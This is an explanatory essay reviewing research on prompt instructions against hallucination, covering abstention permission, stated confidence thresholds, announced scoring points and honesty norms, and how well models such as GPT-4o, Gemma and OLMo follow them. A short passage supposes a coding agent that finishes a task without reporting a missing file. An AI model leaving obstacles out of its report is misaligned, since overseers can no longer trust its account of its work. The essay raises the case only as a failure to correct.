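# Do prompt instructions against hallucination survive rewording and new domains?

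## What an instruction against hallucination does, and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their false answers are often as fluent as their correct ones. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

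In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. They class this as an extrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt itself. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered either 2 or 3 across ten trials, although there is only one.

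The phrase "if you know" in the birthday question is a very simple instruction against hallucination. Developers more often put such instructions in the system prompt, the text they place before the conversation to govern all of the model's replies. Many of these instructions are meant to produce abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". They are popular because they take one sentence and need no retraining. However, an instruction that works in one test may stop working when someone rewords it, uses it with another model or asks different questions.

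### The kinds of instruction

The mildest kind of instruction gives the model permission to decline to answer. Without it, models rarely decline. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of questions weighted towards little-known facts, and the models answered between 96% and 99.9% of the questions. Developers therefore add a line such as "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", one of the wordings that Moon (2026) tried in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, lists permission first among its techniques and says that it "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurement.

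An abstention line specifies the exact reply to give when abstaining. Moon's version is "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The permission line above specifies a reply too, so the two kinds overlap, but Moon's line also rules out any other reply, such as a hedged paragraph.

Unlike either of these, a stated threshold specifies the probability of being right below which the model should abstain. One of Moon's samples centers on the instruction "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure." Announced points guide the same decision by attaching a consequence to each kind of response. Zong and colleagues told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. The points appeared only in the prompt and were not used to train the models.

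General norms of honesty mention neither numbers nor consequences. Zong and colleagues put five such norms in the system prompt, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence", and put the points in the user's message. OpenAI's (2025) prompting guide for GPT-5.2 recommends a more concrete instruction: "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain." The same block of text includes an instruction to respond to ambiguous questions with clarifying questions or two or three labelled interpretations, which lets the model be careful without saying "I don't know".

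The last kind applies when the developer supplies documents along with the question, as in a support assistant that works from a manual. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has a sample that orders the model to "rely only on the facts that are directly mentioned in that context" and to report the information as unavailable if the text lacks it. Here "unsupported" matters as much as "false", since a true statement that the manual does not contain still breaks the instruction. Google also warns against overdoing it. A broad order such as "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic arithmetic on the figures in front of it, and Google would rather have developers ask for calculation from the text and then add "Do not introduce external information." (Its own longer sample, for a strictly grounded assistant, nevertheless forbids inferring from the supplied facts.)

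Developers mix these freely. For example, Zong and colleagues' I-CALM method combines the norms and the points with a request that the model state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

### What an instruction can change

None of these lines adds to the model's knowledge, which is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. A prompt does not change the weights, so if a model has never learned a birthday, no wording of the instruction will retrieve it. An instruction can change which candidate answers the model gives and which it withholds. When documents are supplied, it can also change how much the model relies on them rather than on its training, but then the knowledge comes from the documents.

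Zong and colleagues state that their method improves the selection of answers but does not change factual competence. Their results are consistent with this. When they counted every candidate answer, including guesses the models initially withheld, the share of wrong answers changed only modestly as they added parts of the prompt.

An instruction that makes a model abstain more often will usually cause it to withhold some wrong answers, which helps the user, and some right ones, which hurts the user. How many of each it withholds has to be measured, so it is hard to judge an instruction's worth from its wording.

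### The scoring rule behind a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how the field tests its models. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions, as some exams do, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

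Moon sets out a later form of their rule. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores t, a number between 0 and 1 that appears in the prompt. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Then:

- answering earns, on average, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p;
- abstaining earns t for certain.

Answering therefore gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

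The 2025 paper puts the same rule on a different scale, where a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. Answering then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k), so a cut-off of t requires a penalty k of t/(1 − t). Subtracting t from each of the three scores in the later form and dividing by 1 − t gives the same scale, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Shifting and stretching a scale cannot change which choice has the higher average, so the best decision is the same under both forms.

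A threshold of 0.5 thus means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, a slip that Moon corrects. A penalty of 2 would put the cut-off at two thirds.)

When a prompt announces points for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, those points always imply a confidence threshold for answering, even if the prompt doesn't state it. Zong and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability of being correct, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. The model therefore has to work out for itself that the break-even probability is 0.7.

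Kalai and colleagues argue that when the penalty for errors is hidden, no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right, because answering readily scores better when the penalty is small and caution scores better when it is large. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can in principle do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers.

The derivation covers what a score-maximiser would do. Moon points out that a real model will do the same only if it can abstain, applies the threshold to its probability of being right, and has a usable estimate of that probability. The last condition depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% confident. A model that is 95% confident about everything will never abstain at a threshold of 0.75, even if it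 applies the rule faithfully. Models may also fail to apply the rule, and the small open models that Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold.

### Counting errors and withheld answers

The main measures are coverage, the false-answer rate and the targeting score. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. The false-answer rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The targeting score is the share of would-be errors that the model withholds minus the share of would-be right answers that it withholds. A score of 1 means that the model withheld every error and no right answers, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than withholding at random. Zong and colleagues took the score from medicine, where it is called Youden's index and is used to rate diagnostic tests. In their version, an abstention counts as a positive test for "this answer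 would have been wrong".

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong if forced to answer them all. A developer tries two instructions, and for simplicity, neither changes the answers the model would give if forced.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 45 | 22 |
| Wrong answers given | 15 | 8 |
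| Abstentions | 40 | 70 |
| Would-be right answers withheld | 5 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Would-be errors withheld | 35 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Coverage | 60% | 30% |
| False-answer rate | 25% | 27% |
| Targeting score | 0.60 | 0.28 |

B lets through fewer wrong answers than A (8 against 15) because the model answers half as many questions under B. Those answers are slightly more likely to be wrong (8 in 30 against 15 in 60), and the model withholds more than half of what it knew. A developer who counts only wrong answers will prefer B, but the targeting score is higher for A, at 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 against 0.84 − 0.56 = 0.28 for B.

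Whether A is the better prompt depends on how much abstaining is worth, which is t in the rule above. At t = 0.5, A scores 65 points and B scores 57. At t = 0.75 they nearly tie, with 75 and 74.5, and a model that abstained on all 100 questions would also score 75. At t = 0.9, B scores 85 and A scores 81, but abstaining on every question would score 90. When errors are harmful enough, a prompt that makes the model abstain indiscriminately can outscore one that makes it abstain mainly where it would be wrong, because the model answers fewer questions.

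Real prompts show the same tension. Zong and colleagues report that on PopQA, permission to say "I don't know" cut the false-answer rate of GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 53% to 22%, but also cut coverage from 97% to 29%. The model withheld 88% of the answers it would have gotten wrong and 53% of those it would have gotten right, for a targeting score of about 0.35. Reporting only the drop in false answers would make the instruction look much better than it was.

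Calculating the targeting score requires knowing what the model would have answered had it not abstained, which ordinary use never reveals. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each "I don't know", within the same reply. Because the prompt tells the model in advance that it can still guess, the model may abstain more readily than it would in a product. Moon instead asked each question a second time with a prompt that forbade abstention. That avoids this problem, but models sometimes change their answer when the prompt changes. In one comparison, Moon's models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than a separate self-check would have, but two other ways of handling the changed answers gave differences of about 1 and about 15.

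Even coverage is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on what the evaluator counts as abstaining. Moon used two methods: a language model that judged the content of each reply, and a fixed rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For one reasoning model, the language model judge classified 20% of replies as abstentions and the fixed rule classified 1%, so two evaluators could report coverage of 80% and 99% from the same transcripts.

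All three measures suit short questions with one checkable answer. They work poorly for a biography with forty correct dates and one false one, or for a reply that hedges or asks for clarification. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own division of answers into right, wrong and "I don't know". When the instruction is to stay within supplied text, the evaluator also has to check whether the documents support each statement, not only whether it is true.

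### What may change around the instruction

People who call an instruction robust may mean that it withstands quite different changes, and a good result under one change is weak evidence about the others.

Researchers can also paraphrase the instruction itself, rewording it in a way meant to keep its meaning. The scoring rule allows an unusually strict version of this test. "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure" and "a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1, and 'I don't know' earns nothing" share little wording but call for the same decisions, so a model that applied the rule would treat them alike.

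Researchers can also keep the instruction fixed and paraphrase the question. If a model answers "Who wrote this novel?" but abstains on "This novel is the work of which author?", its decision depended on something other than whether it knew the author.

Domain shift is a difference between the questions used to tune or test an instruction and the questions it is later used on. It can make results worse even when the instruction works exactly as before. Suppose prompt A is used on a harder subject, where the model would get only 20 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and the prompt still withholds 70% of would-be errors and 10% of would-be right answers. The model now gives 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The false-answer rate rises from 25% to 57%, while the targeting score stays at 0.60. A user could fairly say that the prompt had failed on the new subject, although the model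 still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

Developers routinely keep the same system prompt when they move to a new version of a model. The new version may simultaneously differ in the facts it has learned, its confidence in them, and its training on when to decline to answer.

Finally, the rest of the prompt can matter, including any persona, length rule, long document or other prohibitions. Google reports that in complex requests Gemini 3 may drop a prohibition that comes too early, and advises developers to put prohibitions at the end of their instructions. So whether a model follows an instruction not to guess may depend on where it appears, even if the wording is unchanged.

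## The case that an instruction can set a working rule for when to answer

An instruction against guessing is most likely to survive rewording and new domains if models use two steps to decide whether to answer. The model would first form an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, then compare that estimate with a cut-off set by the prompt. Two prompts that convey the same cut-off should then have the same effect, even if their wording differs. The effect should also carry over to new subjects, because the model would form an estimate for every question.

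*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for this view. The team, mainly at Google DeepMind, ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. Their conclusions therefore apply to models that already abstain fairly often when invited to.

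### Whether confidence predicts abstention

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 hard factual questions, and the researchers gave each one four options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 of these questions and could not abstain. The researchers then asked the models to rate their confidence in words, but the main measure of confidence was the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. They used a separate 1,000 questions to rescale this probability so that it matched how often the model was right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. When one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 90% of the time.

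The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." It gave no threshold for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

The researchers then checked what best predicted those abstentions. They compared the confidence measured in the first phase with three alternatives:

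- the difficulty of the question, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled;
- how closely reference text retrieved for the question matched it;
- a numerical summary of the question's topic and phrasing.

Confidence had roughly nine times the effect of any other factor, and difficulty added almost nothing once confidence was accounted for. This is evidence against the idea that the model abstains on questions that merely look hard or obscure. The evidence is not decisive, because the summary of topic and phrasing kept only 23% of the variation in the original measure and may have missed the features that mattered.

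Kumaran and colleagues also estimated the confidence cut-off that GPT-4o seemed to use. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. The change around that point was gradual, with a 10-point rise in confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The exact cut-off deserves little weight, because the coefficients they print for the calculation with confidence alone put it at about 56% (2.746 divided by 4.871), and only the calculation with all the other predictors gives something near 77%. Under the same prompt, the cut-off was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma.

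GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it would have given the same answers in both phases, it withheld 63% of its errors and 53% of its right answers, for a targeting score of about 0.10. The same calculation gives scores between 0.06 and 0.14 for the other three models.

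If GPT-4o's confidence ranked its answers as well as the first phase indicates, answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about would have made it right on more than 80% of them, a much better result than it got. This is good evidence for the first step, the internal estimate, but the prompt made poor use of that estimate.

### Changing confidence inside the model

A correlation between confidence and abstention does not show that one causes the other. The third phase tested for causation with activation steering. This requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma, whose weights are public.

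Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a prompt. Activation steering adds a set of values to those numbers while the model is running, without changing the prompt or the weights. To find these values, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma was much more confident in its best answer than in the abstain option (64% against 12% on average) and 25 on which the two were nearly level (29% against 27%). Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding the difference to the activations pushes Gemma towards its high-confidence state, and subtracting it does the opposite.

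On 500 other questions, all asked with the same prompt, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and that the prompt's wording does not determine the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the model is using an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The researchers chose their 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to the abstain option, so the direction they extracted may partly represent a tendency to pick that option. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the decision rule. But their measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma replies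 with whichever option has the highest probability, so the measure comes close to restating the outcome.

The accuracy figures raise the same doubt, because steering changed how often Gemma answered far more than how accurate its answers were. Between the two extremes, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

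The fourth phase is the closest to what a developer would do. The researchers told each model to choose an answer, privately rate from 0 to 100 the probability that it was correct, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Otherwise it should choose option 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. They repeated the 1,000 questions at eleven thresholds from 0% to 100%. (Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording, so they used a paraphrase that worked.)

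All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the confidence from the first phase affected abstention about equally, and the two together predicted abstentions far better than the threshold alone. The two-step view predicts this, since at the same threshold a model should abstain when it is unsure and answer when it is confident.

However, the models did not apply the stated threshold exactly. A model that did would be equally likely to answer and to abstain when the threshold equalled its confidence. The researchers fitted an equation for the threshold at which each model is in fact equally likely to do either. For GPT-4o, this threshold is 1.80 times the model's confidence minus 97.6, with both in percentage points. The table applies each model's equation to an answer in which it has 80% confidence.

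| Model | Share of questions abstained on when no threshold was stated | Stated threshold at which an 80%-confident answer has even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | – | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 46% |

All four models were too cautious at this level of confidence. DeepSeek came closest to the instruction on average, but its behavior changed very gradually with the threshold. Even at a stated threshold 40 points below the one at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, it would still abstain about a quarter of the time.

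GPT-4o's caution is most obvious at low thresholds. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was 10%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model applying the rule would never abstain at 10%. The prompt may have contributed by presenting abstention as a request for expert help, which sounds more useful than "I don't know".

Raising the threshold made GPT-4o's answers more reliable, but only by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase. A developer who raised it from 50% to 90% could expect an improvement of four or five points. A user could therefore infer little from the threshold about how reliable the answers GPT-4o still gave would be.

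There is some evidence that models do better when the prompt separates the steps. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), whose results Moon summarizes, told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. The strongest models declined more often as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would have earned the most points. They made better choices about when to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This gives some support to the two-step view, because it means a model can fail to apply a rule even when it can carry out each part.

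### What the confidence signal tracks

The two-step view also requires the internal estimate to be about correctness. A follow-up by the first author casts doubt on this, at least for confidence expressed in words. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before they knew they would be able to abstain. Later they saw their answer again and had to decide whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". This design allows a comparison of how well the earlier rating predicts whether the answer was right and whether the model chose to send it.

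In four models that do not reason at length before answering, Kumaran found that confidence ratings were better at predicting the later decision whether to answer than at predicting whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ratings chosen from verbal labels such as "likely" scored between 0.53 and 0.65 at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.05 to 0.26 higher at predicting the decision, in all eight combinations of model and question set. The probabilities that the models assigned to their chosen options scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and were not consistently better at predicting the decision.

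Kumaran then removed from the ratings whatever they shared with those probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same gap, on question sets that included very difficult ones.

Part of this supports the case for a working rule. In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision before the prompt about abstaining had appeared. If a model carries such a state from the answer to the decision, an instruction could act on it. But the state seems to be mostly a readiness to commit to the answer, and only loosely an estimate of whether the answer is right. Models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and question set, by 3 to 22 percentage points. These differences correspond to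 targeting scores of 0.03 to 0.22, which suggests that the modest scores in the earlier experiment were not peculiar to its prompts.

### Confidence, points and norms in one prompt

If a single sentence makes poor use of the signal, a fuller prompt might do better, which is the idea behind I-CALM. Zong and colleagues began with three questions a person might consider before stating something as fact, and each part of their prompt corresponds to one of them. The request for a confidence number corresponds to whether the person knows enough, the points to what would happen if they were wrong, and the norms to whether it would be responsible to say it.

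The two-stage test requires a best guess after each "I don't know", so the researchers could mark an answer to every question. They could then distinguish a model that declines questions it would have got wrong from one that just answers fewer questions.

The researchers ran the main comparison on the 14,267 questions of PopQA. Besides the prompt that only permits "I don't know", the main alternative to I-CALM was plain confidence ranking. They asked for an answer and a confidence number, with no points and no norms, then kept the most confident answers until coverage equaled I-CALM's. This amounts to an external threshold, a rule in outside software that withholds an answer when its confidence score is too low.

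| Model | Method | Coverage | False-answer rate | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 0.04 |
| | Confidence ranking | 56% | 32.3% | 0.48 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.00 |
| | Confidence ranking | 71% | 33.0% | 0.33 |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 96% | 68.3% | 0.05 |
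| | Confidence ranking | 45% | 57.1% | 0.28 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 0.49 |

I-CALM clearly beats having no instruction. Its targeting scores are several times those in the multiple-choice experiment, although the two are not strictly comparable because the questions and models differ. Confidence ranking gave fewer false answers than I-CALM at the same coverage on GPT-5 mini, and the two methods were close on Gemini. I-CALM won by a wide margin only on Llama, the smallest and oldest of the three models.

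Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in the targeting score over the strongest alternative at the same coverage. That figure averages an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain on Gemini and a 78% gain on Llama, so most of the improvement comes from Llama. The OpenAI model may not have been GPT-5 mini, because the paper's appendix lists the identifier for GPT-5.5 next to that name.

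The GPT-5 mini result matters for the two-step view because the ranking used the model's own stated confidence, while outside software applied the cut-off. If the model had applied a rule to its own confidence as well as the software did, the ranking should have had no advantage. But I-CALM made the stated confidence more accurate and needs no extra software, so some developers may accept a result that is a few points lower.

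Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's decisions about when to answer tracked its stated confidence. The guesses it had first withheld clustered around a confidence of 0.3 and were mostly wrong, while the right answers it gave were mostly at 0.8 or above. GPT-4o mini showed the same general pattern, although it gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, including many wrong ones. A prompt can therefore sort answers by confidence even when the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated.

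### What each part of the prompt contributes

The researchers also removed one part of the prompt at a time, using GPT-5 mini on PopQA. With the full prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions, 36% of those answers were wrong, and the targeting score was 0.44.

Removing the points raised coverage to 76% and the false-answer rate to 43%, and lowered the targeting score to 0.33. Removing the norms had a similar but smaller effect, raising coverage to 68% and the false-answer rate to 42%, and lowering the score to 0.38. On Gemini and Llama, by contrast, adding the norms to a prompt that already had the other parts brought the largest single gain.

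Removing the request for a confidence number instead lowered coverage to 25%. Only 26% of the remaining answers were wrong, but the targeting score fell to 0.30 because the model withheld many answers it knew. Having to state a number apparently helped the model choose which questions to answer, as one would expect if stating it makes the model use its internal estimate when deciding.

Whether such an instruction works may depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence under an announced penalty for errors, then added the instruction "Use this confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN". This addition changed almost nothing. The models kept answering, and as the penalty grew, their average scores fell below zero on the harder question sets. Asking for confidence can still improve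 decisions, as it did in I-CALM.

A model following such a rule should also change how often it answers when the points change. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the break-even probability from 60% to 90%, so the model should answer fewer questions. Under the full I-CALM prompt, however, GPT-5 mini answered 59% of questions at a reward of 0.2, 56% at 0.4, 59% at 0.6 and 60% at 0.8. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but in a version of the prompt without norms, the false-answer rate was 42.5% with that penalty and 41.8% with a penalty of 1.

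Mentioning a reward for abstaining made the model answer less often. In the version without norms, adding a reward of 0.4 cut coverage from 85% to 69%. Within the ordinary range, the size of the reward had little effect. An absurdly large reward of 40 points did make the model more cautious, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given, even though abstaining every time would have scored far more. Multiplying all the points by 10, 100 or 1,000 also changed little. That is correct for a model following the rule, because scaling doesn't change the break-even probability, but it would also happen if the model's decisions depended little on the numbers.

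The effects of the norms are also hard to explain on the two-step view. None of the norms mentions abstaining, probabilities or a cut-off, yet each one lowered the false-answer rate when Zong and colleagues used it alone. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" lowered it from 41.8% to 36.5%, and "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding" lowered it to 38.3%. A defender of the view can reply that such sentences can lead the model to raise its standards in general, without needing a number. That is plausible for the sentence about evidence, but it is harder to see what cut-off the one about reason and clarity conveys.

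The two-step view can accommodate most of these results if it drops the idea of an exact threshold. Instructions would then make a model more or less careful, the model would withhold the answers it is least confident in, and the numbers in the prompt would be a rough guide at best. A developer could still choose a prompt by testing several and measuring the results. But there would be less reason to expect the same results after rewording, because a sentence that sounds slightly more cautious might move the cut-off even if its literal meaning is the same.

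### Instructions to report obstacles

Developers can also use instructions to address what a model leaves out. Suppose a coding agent, a model that does programming tasks by itself, finds that a file it needs is missing and finishes the rest of the task without mentioning the problem. The developer could add an instruction to report anything that blocked its work.

This failure of honesty is related to factual hallucination but distinct from it, because the model omits something that happened and need not assert anything false. It is also probably easier to correct with a prompt. The record of the agent's work shows that a file was missing, so an instruction to report this only requires the model to repeat information it already has. An instruction to abstain when unsure depends on the model's estimate of what it knows, and the model gets no error message when that estimate is wrong.

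## The case that models react to the wording and not to the rule

A model may be able to estimate how likely it is to be right and still not use that estimate when a prompt tells it to. On the view that models react to wording, an instruction about uncertainty mainly makes "I don't know" a more likely reply, because the model has learned that prompts of that form often go with it. On this view, the probability named in the prompt has little effect.

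A cautious instruction should make a model abstain more often whether the model follows the rule or reacts to the wording, so a developer who measures only the abstention rate cannot tell which is happening. The two views differ on what happens when the prompt is reworded or the subject changes. If the model is reacting to the wording, a developer whose instruction works on one set of questions has little reason to expect the same result with another phrasing or another set.

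Researchers can test whether a model follows the rule or reacts to the wording by changing the threshold and the wording one at a time. A model that follows the rule should respond to changes in the threshold.

### The abstention line against the threshold

Moon made both changes on the same questions. The main test used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), three from each of four open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The three were saved after training on example replies, after training on preferences between replies, and on release. The 12 results are not independent, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 had nearly the same training after the initial stage.

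The models answered 500 short factual questions, half from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The rule began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gave abstaining 75% of the score for a right answer. Other runs used 50% or 90%, or left the rule out. Half of the runs also included the abstention line, which allowed only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are among eight further models that Moon tested less fully.

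| Model | Abstention line | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, as released | No | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| | Yes | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
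| | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the abstention line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should raise abstention, but increasing it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Even when the prompt contained no rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

A defender of the working rule can point out that abstention in the 12 checkpoints had almost no room to rise once it stood at 93%. But four of the other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

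The other reply is that a model could follow the rule and still abstain equally often at every threshold, if it rated nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right. This is plausible, because with the abstention line, the released OLMo 3 behaved as if it rated 483 of the 500 questions below 50%, and when Moon made it answer those, it got only 32% of them right. But the models could have done better than abstain on almost every question. Moon found that using a recalibrated self-check outside the model to decide when to answer would have produced answers to 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers would have been right.

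The abstention line was also slightly selective, though it made the models decline most questions. At the 75% threshold, they answered about 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Assuming they would have given the same answers in both cases, they withheld about 97% of their wrong answers and 84% of their right ones, for a targeting score of about 0.13.

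### Decisions that break the rule whatever the model believes

It is usually hard to show that a model has broken a stated threshold, because nobody can observe its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Moon's second test avoids this by comparing the model's decisions on the same question at several thresholds.

Suppose a model declines a question when the threshold is 50% but answers the same question when the threshold is 90%. If it is following the rule, its estimate of the chance that its answer is right must be at most 50% in the first case and more than 90% in the second. No single estimate fits both decisions. The argument assumes only that the estimate stays the same, so it holds even for a badly calibrated model.

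Moon looked for such reversals on 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the abstention line. Checkpoints reversed themselves on 13.5% of questions on average. The released OLMo 3 reversed itself on 40.1%, and one version of OLMo 2 on only 1.4%. That version of OLMo 2 answered about 97% of the questions, so it had few chances to reverse, and its low figure is not good evidence of obedience.

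Some reversals may be noise. When Moon drew five random replies to each of 100 questions at the 75% threshold, the released OLMo 3 made the same choice all five times on only 45% of them. The main runs did not use random sampling, but a small change in the prompt could still change a decision that was nearly even. The stated threshold may also change how confident the model is. But noise alone should not make abstention fall on average as the threshold rises.

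### Giving the model the probability

Perhaps the small models would apply the threshold if they had a decent estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Their stated confidence was a poor estimate. Eight of the 12 checkpoints gave at least 93% of their answers a 90% or higher chance of being right, but no checkpoint got more than 61% right when it had to answer every question.

Moon therefore supplied the estimate. The prompt showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, repeated the rule, and asked the model to give the answer or abstain. The stated probability ranged from 20% to 95% and the threshold was 50%, 75% or 90%, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

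As the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, the right choice changes from answering to abstaining if the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, but stays the same if it is 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon measured how much less likely the model became to give the answer in cases where the choice should change, and subtracted the drop in cases where it should not. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

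The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A gradual response can lower the score even when the cut-offs are in the right places, but a moderately gradual one would still score about 0.22. The released OLMo 3 scored highest, at 0.093. Its cut-off was the supplied probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, that cut-off rose from 55% to 68%, about a third of the required distance.

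The result is clearest for OLMo 3, which relied mostly on the probability given in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as this probability, so they may have discounted the probability rather than ignored the threshold.

When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models could apply the rule to some extent in the abstract, but hardly did so when they had an answer of their own to consider. Two larger models show a similar gap between being able to compare a probability with a threshold and doing so unprompted. Even with a real answer in the prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide about their own answers without a supplied probability, raising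 the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Penalties that should have stopped the models answering

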